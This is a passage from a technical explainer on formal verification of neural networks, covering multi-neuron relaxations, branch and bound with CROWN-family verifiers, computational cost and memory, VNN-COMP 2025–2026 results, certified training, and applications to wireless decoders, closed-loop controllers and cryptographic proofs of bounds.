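A multi-neuron relaxation addresses that dependence by constraining several activations together. Let r₁ and r₂ be the outputs of the two ReLUs in the example. Their separate intervals allow r₂ = 2 and r₁ = 0, a difference of 2. To bound r₂ − r₁, a program can consider the four combinations of active and inactive states. If z₂ is inactive, the difference is at most 0. If only z₂ is active, it is at most 1.5, because z₁ ≤ 0 limits how large z₂ can be. If both are active, it equals −2x₂ − 0.5, which is also at most 1.5. So r₂ − r₁ ≤ 1.5 in every case. In this small network, that constraint is already the answer, but in a deeper one it would tighten the bounds on all the later layers.

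The work grows quickly with the number of neurons in a group. Shmuel and Katz build constraints whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1, and each constraint involves at least two neurons. A group of two neurons allows four combinations of coefficients, a group of three allows 20 and a group of four allows 72. Their method, partial multi-neuron relaxation, therefore selects only two or three neurons in one layer. It selects them with a score originally designed to choose which neuron to split, since both tasks require finding the neurons whose loose lines weaken the result most.

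They added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on 344 questions about MNIST networks, with a time limit of just under four hours each. Marabou solved 301 questions with partial relaxation, 202 with DeepPoly alone, and 94 when it built constraints for nearly all the neurons. (For DeepPoly on the piecewise-linear networks, the text gives 156 solved questions but the table gives 174, which agrees with the total of 202.) On a network with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs, the three versions solved 98, 33 and 0 of 100 questions.

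The version that constrained nearly all neurons did best on only one network, which used products and softmax. It solved all 36 questions, compared with 29 for the partial version, but took 6,485 seconds on average instead of 54. Shmuel and Katz wrote both versions, so the comparison shows the value of selecting neurons within their framework but doesn't rank the method against other multi-neuron verifiers.

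### Splitting intervals

The other way past the barrier is branch and bound, which picks a neuron, splits its interval into two parts and bounds the output separately on each. The lowest of the resulting bounds holds for the whole region. The verifier then splits any part whose bound is still not positive.

Splitting z₂ at zero in the two-neuron network makes the linear bounds on ReLU(z₂) exact, because ReLU(z₂) equals z₂ on one side and 0 on the other. With the adaptive slope of 1 for ReLU(z₁), both pieces then have a lower bound of −1.5. This is the exact minimum, obtained with a single split and no slope search.

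Splitting z₁ works less well:

| Piece | Adaptive rule alone | With a multiplier for the split | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0 | −2.5 | −1.75 | −1.5 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | −2 | −1.75 | −1.5 |

In the first row, the rule replaces ReLU(z₁) with z₁, which is exact when z₁ is positive. But it then minimises over the whole input square, including the corner where z₁ is −1.5, which is outside this piece.

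*Beta-CROWN* corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. In the piece where z₁ ≥ 0, subtracting βz₁ from the linear function cannot raise it, so the result is still a sound lower bound. With β = 0.5, the function becomes x₂ − 0.75, whose minimum over the square is −1.75. The program can adjust β and the slopes together by gradient steps, and the backward pass needs only one extra term per split.

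Ignoring the split conditions also makes branch and bound with plain backward substitution incomplete, as Xu and colleagues prove. A verifier can choose splits that contradict each other, such as x ≤ 0 for one neuron and x ≥ 1 for another. No input satisfies both, but backward substitution still returns a bound for this empty piece, and the bound may be negative. If it is still negative once all the neurons are split, the verifier cannot resolve the piece. Xu and colleagues also prove that checking these final pieces with a linear program makes the method complete. Their verifier calls the linear programming solver only when about 12,000 unresolved pieces have accumulated.

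They compared it with BaBSR, an earlier verifier that solves a linear program for each piece. Both used the same basic rule for choosing splits, on three CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of one hour per question:

| Test | BaBSR: seconds | Branches | Timed out | α-CROWN: seconds | Branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 523 | 585 | 0% | 12 | 2,589 | 0% |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 | 1,843 | 35% | 634 | 96,755 | 13% |
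| Wide network | 3,326 | 455 | 50% | 375 | 53,481 | 8.5% |
| Deep network | 2,855 | 365 | 54% | 82 | 1,439 | 1.6% |

α-CROWN needed more branches in every row, up to 118 times as many, and still finished sooner. Dividing the average times by the average numbers of branches, each branch took between 140 and 1,000 times less time than with BaBSR. Much of this comes from the graphics processor, which bounds hundreds of pieces at once. Another verifier that used a graphics processor and no linear programs was much closer. It took 628 seconds on the hard questions, slightly less than α-CROWN, and 230 seconds on the deep network.

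### Where to split a curve

The obvious place to split a ReLU is zero, but for a sigmoid or a sine the verifier must also choose the split point. GenBaB, from *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), chooses the point that minimises the area between the upper and lower lines, summed over the two pieces.

For the sigmoid between −2 and 3, where the area is 0.53 without a split, the total depends strongly on the point:

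| Splitting point | Total area with the best lines on each piece |
|---|---|
| 0, the inflection point | 0.36 |
| 0.14, VeriNet's choice | 0.33 |
| 0.5, the middle | 0.29 |
| 1.5, the smallest total area | 0.19 |

The best point is far from the inflection point. Between −2 and 1.5 the sigmoid is close to a straight line, and most of the bend is in the short remaining piece.

Finding this point for every neuron during verification would be slow, so GenBaB computes it in advance for a grid of values of l and u and stores the results in a table. During verification, it looks up the nearest entry, or splits in the middle if the table has none. An imprecise entry affects only tightness, since every splitting point is sound. If several nonlinear units share an input, as in an LSTM, GenBaB adds their areas, because one split changes the lines around all of them.

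To decide which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates the output bound after each candidate split by reusing linear bounds it has already computed, without a full backward pass. On a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, GenBaB raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%. Shi and colleagues report that strongly nonlinear functions like sine benefit most. GenBaB chooses the stored points by area, so they are good guesses but not always the best choices for the output bound.

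### Shrinking the region after a split

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses the split conditions to remove inputs outside a piece. In the piece where z₁ ≤ 0, the inputs satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.5. Since each input is at least −1, the other can be at most 0.5, so the input square shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0.5] in each direction. The interval for z₂ then narrows from ±2 to ±1.5, its upper line drops, and the lower bound on the output rises from −2 to the exact −1.5. This is better than the −1.75 from the multiplier alone, because clipping also changes the lines.

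Clipping doesn't always help. In the piece where z₁ ≥ 0, the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ −0.5 excludes one corner of the square, but each input can still take any value in its original range. *Clip-and-Verify* can also use the conditions to tighten the intervals of hidden neurons directly. It handles the constraints on a graphics processor without an external solver, and reports up to 96% fewer subproblems on some benchmarks.

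### Why the rule for each neuron must stay cheap

Branch and bound makes the time per neuron more important, because the verifier may have to choose lines again on every piece. The hard questions in Xu and colleagues' test needed 96,755 branches on average. If the lines of 3,000 neurons changed on each branch, one such question would require about 290 million choices of lines. At a hundredth of a second each, one after another, these choices would take 34 days. A closed formula needs only a few arithmetic operations per choice, and a graphics processor can evaluate it for thousands of neurons at once.

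Verifiers therefore tend to run their slow computations before the splitting starts. GenBaB fills its table once per network. Shmuel and Katz apply multi-neuron constraints only to the initial bounds and then return to DeepPoly, because repeating the full method on every piece would take too long.

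## Running time, memory and the sizes of network reached

CROWN's running time goes almost entirely into matrix products, whose number grows with the square of the network's depth, rather than into choosing the lines that bound each neuron.

### Where m²n³ comes from

Suppose a network has m layers of n neurons each. To bound the neurons in layer k, backward substitution starts with that layer's weight matrix, which has one row per neuron. At each earlier layer, it scales the columns by the slopes of the chosen lines, which takes n² multiplications, then multiplies the result by the earlier layer's weights, which takes n³. It needs k − 1 such matrix products to reach the input.

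Every layer needs its own pass, because its intervals determine its lines. That makes 0 + 1 + … + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2 matrix products for the lower bounds and the same number for the upper bounds, or m(m − 1)n³ multiplications in total. Zhang and colleagues give this as O(m²n³). Doubling the width therefore multiplies the work by eight, and doubling the depth by about four. Running the network on a single image takes about mn² multiplications.

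The four-layer MNIST network from the earlier tests has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten outputs. Bounding the first hidden layer takes no matrix products, the second takes one and the third takes two. Computing both lower and upper bounds for these layers takes 5.4 billion multiplications in total. Bounding the margin adds a few million, because that pass starts from a single row. The formula m²n³ gives 17 billion because it ignores constant factors and treats the output layer as if it were as wide as the others.

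### The share taken by the single-neuron rule

The ReLU rule needs about ten operations per neuron. For a sigmoid, two binary searches with 15 halvings each, at roughly 50 operations per halving, need about 1,500. On the same network, the rough totals are:

| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| All intervals with CROWN | 5,400 million |
| CROWN-IBP (interval arithmetic, then one backward pass) | 8.7 million |
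| One backward pass for the margin, with stored intervals | 2.9 million |
| Lines for 3,072 sigmoids by binary search | 4.6 million |
| Lines for 3,072 ReLUs | 0.03 million |

In full CROWN, the ReLU lines account for less than a hundred-thousandth of the work, and the binary searches for less than a thousandth. The measured times differ by more than these fractions. On networks of this size, Zhong and colleagues report 0.44 seconds on one processor core for CROWN with ReLU, 0.47 with sigmoid and 0.46 with tanh. The extra 5% to 7% is probably because a processor can do many multiplications at once in a matrix product but must run a search step by step. In 2018, the extra time for S-shaped functions was 16% to 40%, so it seems to depend heavily on the software.

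The constant-time rule matters more when the rest of the calculation takes little work. With CROWN-IBP, binary searches would increase the work by about half. In branch and bound, a verifier that keeps its stored intervals needs only one backward pass per piece, and rebuilding every sigmoid's lines by binary search would take more operations than that pass. VeriNet's iteration needs about three steps instead of 15, which would cut the work of searching to a fifth.

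Slower bounding rules take up most of the running time even in full CROWN. At a hundredth of a second per neuron, roughly LinSyn's upper limit, 3,072 neurons take half a minute, or 70 times as long as the whole CROWN pass. A gradient search for each neuron, as in POPQORN, has the same problem.

### Graphics processors and computation graphs

Graphics processors multiply large matrices quickly, but multiplying a single row by a weight matrix leaves most of their capacity idle. In branch and bound, a verifier can stack the rows from many pieces into one matrix. It scales each row by its piece's slopes, but all the rows share the network's weights, so one matrix product moves them all back a layer. Li and colleagues say α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once this way.

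The underlying library, auto_LiRPA (automatic linear relaxation based perturbation analysis), dates from 2020. It derives bounds automatically from an ordinary network program supplied by the user. It treats the network as a computation graph whose nodes are elementary operations, such as a matrix product or a ReLU. Each operation has its own bounding rule, and the library works backwards through the graph, applying one rule at a time.

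In many modern networks, a node feeds several later nodes, so the library has to add up the coefficients from all of them before it replaces the node. For y = ReLU(x) − x with x between −1 and 1, the lower line with slope 1 contributes a coefficient of 1 and the direct connection contributes −1. These sum to 0, so the lower bound is 0, which is exact.

### Memory and convolutions

A backward pass stores one coefficient for every pairing of a neuron in the layer it is bounding with a neuron in the layer it has reached. For two layers of 1,024 neurons each, this is about a million numbers, or 4 megabytes. The image classifier VGGNet-16 has 3.2 million neurons in each of its first two layers. A full matrix between them would have 10 trillion entries and occupy about 41 terabytes.

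Most of those entries are zero. A neuron in the second layer takes input from a 3 × 3 window of positions with 64 values at each, so it depends on only 576 neurons in the first. Storing just these patches of coefficients takes about 7 gigabytes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* points out that α-CROWN's software uses patches because the full matrix would not fit on a graphics processor. The saving shrinks as the backward pass reaches earlier layers, because the window that affects each neuron grows. Processing the rows in groups also reduces memory use, without changing the bounds.

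### Fewer and cheaper inner bounds

One way to reduce the number of backward passes is to compute the hidden neurons' intervals with interval arithmetic, as CROWN-IBP does. This reduces the work on the MNIST network by a factor of about 600, but usually makes the intervals wider.

The other saving is specific to ReLU and similar functions. If interval arithmetic shows that a ReLU is always active or always inactive, its two lines are exact and a narrower interval can't improve them, so the program can leave that neuron's row out of the backward pass. If a tenth of the neurons in each layer have intervals that cross zero, this removes nine tenths of the matrix work without loosening the output bound. Inactive neurons also contribute nothing to later layers, so the program can drop their columns. Sigmoid networks don't benefit because a sigmoid is curved on every interval.

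### From 10,000 neurons to 138 million parameters

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2018 that CROWN could certify a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Their largest CIFAR-10 network had five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, or 10,240 in all, and about 23 million weights. One pass over it takes roughly 200 billion multiplications, and the search for the certified radius repeats that pass.

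VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition, is the best record of what current tools attempt. Its organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns ten points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Whoever proposes a benchmark (a set of related questions) sets the time limit for each question, and the limits for a benchmark should total at most six hours.

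α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The 2026 edition had 13 tools from eleven teams and 3,618 questions about 553 networks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Vibecheck came second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it includes slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN. Huan Zhang's team had already won four years in a row by 2024, as Wyllie (2024) reports in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, so 2026 was its sixth consecutive win.

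The networks in 2026 varied enormously in size:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16, photographs | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 minutes |
| cGAN, image generation | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 minutes |
| TLLVerifyBench, lattice networks | 0.02–67 million | 2 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
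| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| ViT, vision transformers | 0.07–0.08 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 0.01 million | 5 | 2 minutes |

VGGNet-16 also appeared in verification work in 2025. It has about 13.6 million ReLUs, about 1,300 times as many neurons as CROWN's 2018 example. It has only six times as many parameters, because a convolution reuses the same weights at every position in the image.

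An entry called SuperSimple uses quickly computed bounds without branch and bound. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without a result if all three fail. It came ninth of the 13 tools, on a machine without a graphics processor. Konstantin Kaulen, its author, intended it as a baseline for identifying benchmarks that have become too easy.

### A large network is not a large certificate

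The competition's organisers set problems on networks of these sizes, but the tools may not have proved anything about the largest ones. The number of inputs that can vary matters as much as the number of parameters. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into small pieces until the linear bounds fit closely. Halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs would produce more pieces than any computer could process.

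For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed the instances that plain CROWN could already verify, so the remaining ones need tighter bounds or splitting. The team also reduced the number of layers and attention heads in the vision transformers and replaced layer normalisation with the simpler batch normalisation. The two transformers classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

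In 2018, CROWN computed sound bounds for the network with 10,240 neurons, but the average l∞ radius it certified was 0.00114, which is too small to be useful. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, this is less than a third of the step between neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image. A certificate of this size rules out no attack that changes the stored image, because any such change alters at least one pixel by a full step.

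A wireless image decoder with only 143,400 parameters is an even clearer example. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) studies a system in which one network turns an image into radio symbols and another reconstructs the image from noisy versions of those symbols. The verifier bounds the average error per pixel over a range of noise. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the error can never exceed 1. After ordinary training, DeepPoly's upper bound for the largest decoder was above 1 at every noise level, making it less informative than the output range alone.

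### Training for certification

Certified training includes a proven bound in the loss. Usually, the program computes a lower bound on the margin for each training image, and the loss penalises the network if that bound is low. Backward substitution is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to raise the bound. A separate proof after training is still needed to guarantee that no attack succeeds.

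Bounds used in training must be very fast to compute. Training on 60,000 MNIST images for 100 rounds requires six million of them. At 0.44 seconds each, full CROWN would take a month on one core. If running time is proportional to the number of multiplications, CROWN-IBP would take a little over an hour.

Such training changes the network being verified, not the tightness of the rule for each neuron. It can reduce the weights and leave fewer ReLUs with crossing intervals, so the lines introduce less error. This is why parallel lines came within four percentage points of the true robust error on one of Salman and colleagues' specially trained networks. The CIFAR-100 networks in VNN-COMP were also trained with CROWN. Such training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unperturbed inputs.

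The wireless study used a related method called GloRo, which penalises an upper bound on how much the decoder can amplify any change in its input. This bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Twenty extra rounds of training reduced the bound from 215.6 to 25.5 for the largest decoder. The certified error then fell from above 1 to 0.85 at the highest noise level and 0.08 at the lowest. Reconstruction quality dropped by 2 decibels.

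GloRo did not help in every case. For the smallest decoder, with 7,700 parameters, the certified error at the lowest noise level was about 0.10 with or without it, and the extra training reduced reconstruction quality by 0.7 decibels.

### Wireless decoding in a tenth of a second

The wireless certificates also depended on how the input was represented. A radio channel can rotate the phase of every symbol by the same unknown angle. Giving each symbol its own interval ignores this shared angle, which is another case of the dependency problem. The study instead added a linear layer in front of the decoder, with two inputs that represent the common rotation.

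The main test combined ten images, five noise levels and seven error limits, with rotations of up to 10 degrees. With GloRo training, separate intervals certified 19 of the 350 cases and the shared rotation certified 192. Without it, neither certified any. DeepPoly took about 0.10 seconds per query on a graphics processor and α-CROWN took 0.11. They certified the same cases, so α-CROWN's slope search had no benefit at these limits.

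A receiver could therefore compute a new certificate whenever its estimate of the channel changes. In a test with real radios, the worst error in 300 transmissions was 0.082, below the largest certified bound of 0.128. However, the certificate only covers noise within three standard deviations on each of 512 coordinates. Each coordinate stays within that range 99.7% of the time, but if the coordinates are independent, all 512 do so only about 25% of the time. The certificate doesn't cover the other transmissions, even if their errors are usually small.

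### Controllers in a closed loop

A network that controls a vehicle runs repeatedly, and each command affects its next input. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) copy the network and the equations of motion once for each time step and join the copies into one computation graph. Backward substitution can then run from a later state to the initial one without losing the dependencies between steps.

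Their tool, CLIPPER, encloses the equations of motion between two faceted surfaces, defined by heights at the points of a grid, and then replaces the surfaces with a pair of planes. Like SLiR, it chooses the slopes first and then computes the offsets that make the planes sound. For CLIPPER, this requires checking only the grid points. Inside the controller, it computes the intervals with interval arithmetic. If the bounds are inconclusive, it can split a neuron's interval or the range of a state variable at any time step.

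Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 standard control problems, eight of which had a true safety statement to prove. It certified six of the eight. The table compares its times in seconds with those of OvertPoly, which uses mixed-integer programs, and CORA, which uses zonotopes:

| Problem | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 60.4 |
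| Oscillator (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 562 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 | 3,941 | 13 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 | unsupported | 265 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 106 | unsupported | 7.4 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | unsupported | inconclusive |

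CLIPPER was much faster than the mixed-integer method, but CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues suggest this is because the set of possible states rotates in these problems. CLIPPER encloses the set in an axis-aligned box, which fits a rotated shape poorly, so it has to split more often.

They also compared CLIPPER's planes with CROWN-style lines for each elementary operation in the unicycle's equations. Decomposing the equations this way took 88 seconds, compared with 12 for CLIPPER, but the resulting set of states had less than a third of the volume. For Swish, decomposition gave much looser bounds than treating the function as a whole, so neither approach is always tighter.

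### Proving that a CROWN bound is correct

PANDA, Zhong and colleagues' system for certifying a network with secret weights, produces a cryptographic proof that covers the validity of the lines bounding each neuron, the matrix products, the signs of the coefficients and the rounding. Another party can check this proof without repeating the calculation.

For a crossing ReLU, the proof shows that the upper line meets the function at l and u, and that the lower line passes through the origin and has a slope a that satisfies a(a − 1) = 0, so a is 0 or 1.

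For an S-shaped function, PANDA's four-point check must not reveal which of the points lie outside [l, u], because that depends on the secret weights. PANDA therefore uses the same conditions in every case. For an upper line h_U and the positive point z₂ where the curve has the line's slope, it requires

(u − z₂)(h_U(z₂) − σ(z₂)) ≥ 0.

If z₂ is less than u, this forces the line to be on or above the curve at z₂. If z₂ is greater than u, the line has to be on or below the curve there. Soundness doesn't require this second condition, but CROWN's lines always satisfy it. Every S-shaped neuron therefore needs the same number of checks, however long the search for its lines took.

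On one processor core, the times for MNIST networks were:

| Network | CROWN alone | Producing the proof | Checking the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.22 s | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| 4 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| 4 × 1,024, sigmoid | 0.47 s | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB |
| 4 × 1,024, tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

The four-layer networks have 2.9 million parameters. An earlier system, FairProof, could handle only about 100 parameters, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. PANDA's running time grows at the same rate as CROWN's, but producing a proof for the four-layer networks takes 500 to 700 times as long as running CROWN.

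Sigmoid and tanh add about 45% to the time needed to produce a proof, compared with 5% to 7% for CROWN alone. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the additional checks for each neuron. The timed program used simpler versions of the cryptographic protocols, which do not hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that hiding them would increase the time by a small constant factor.
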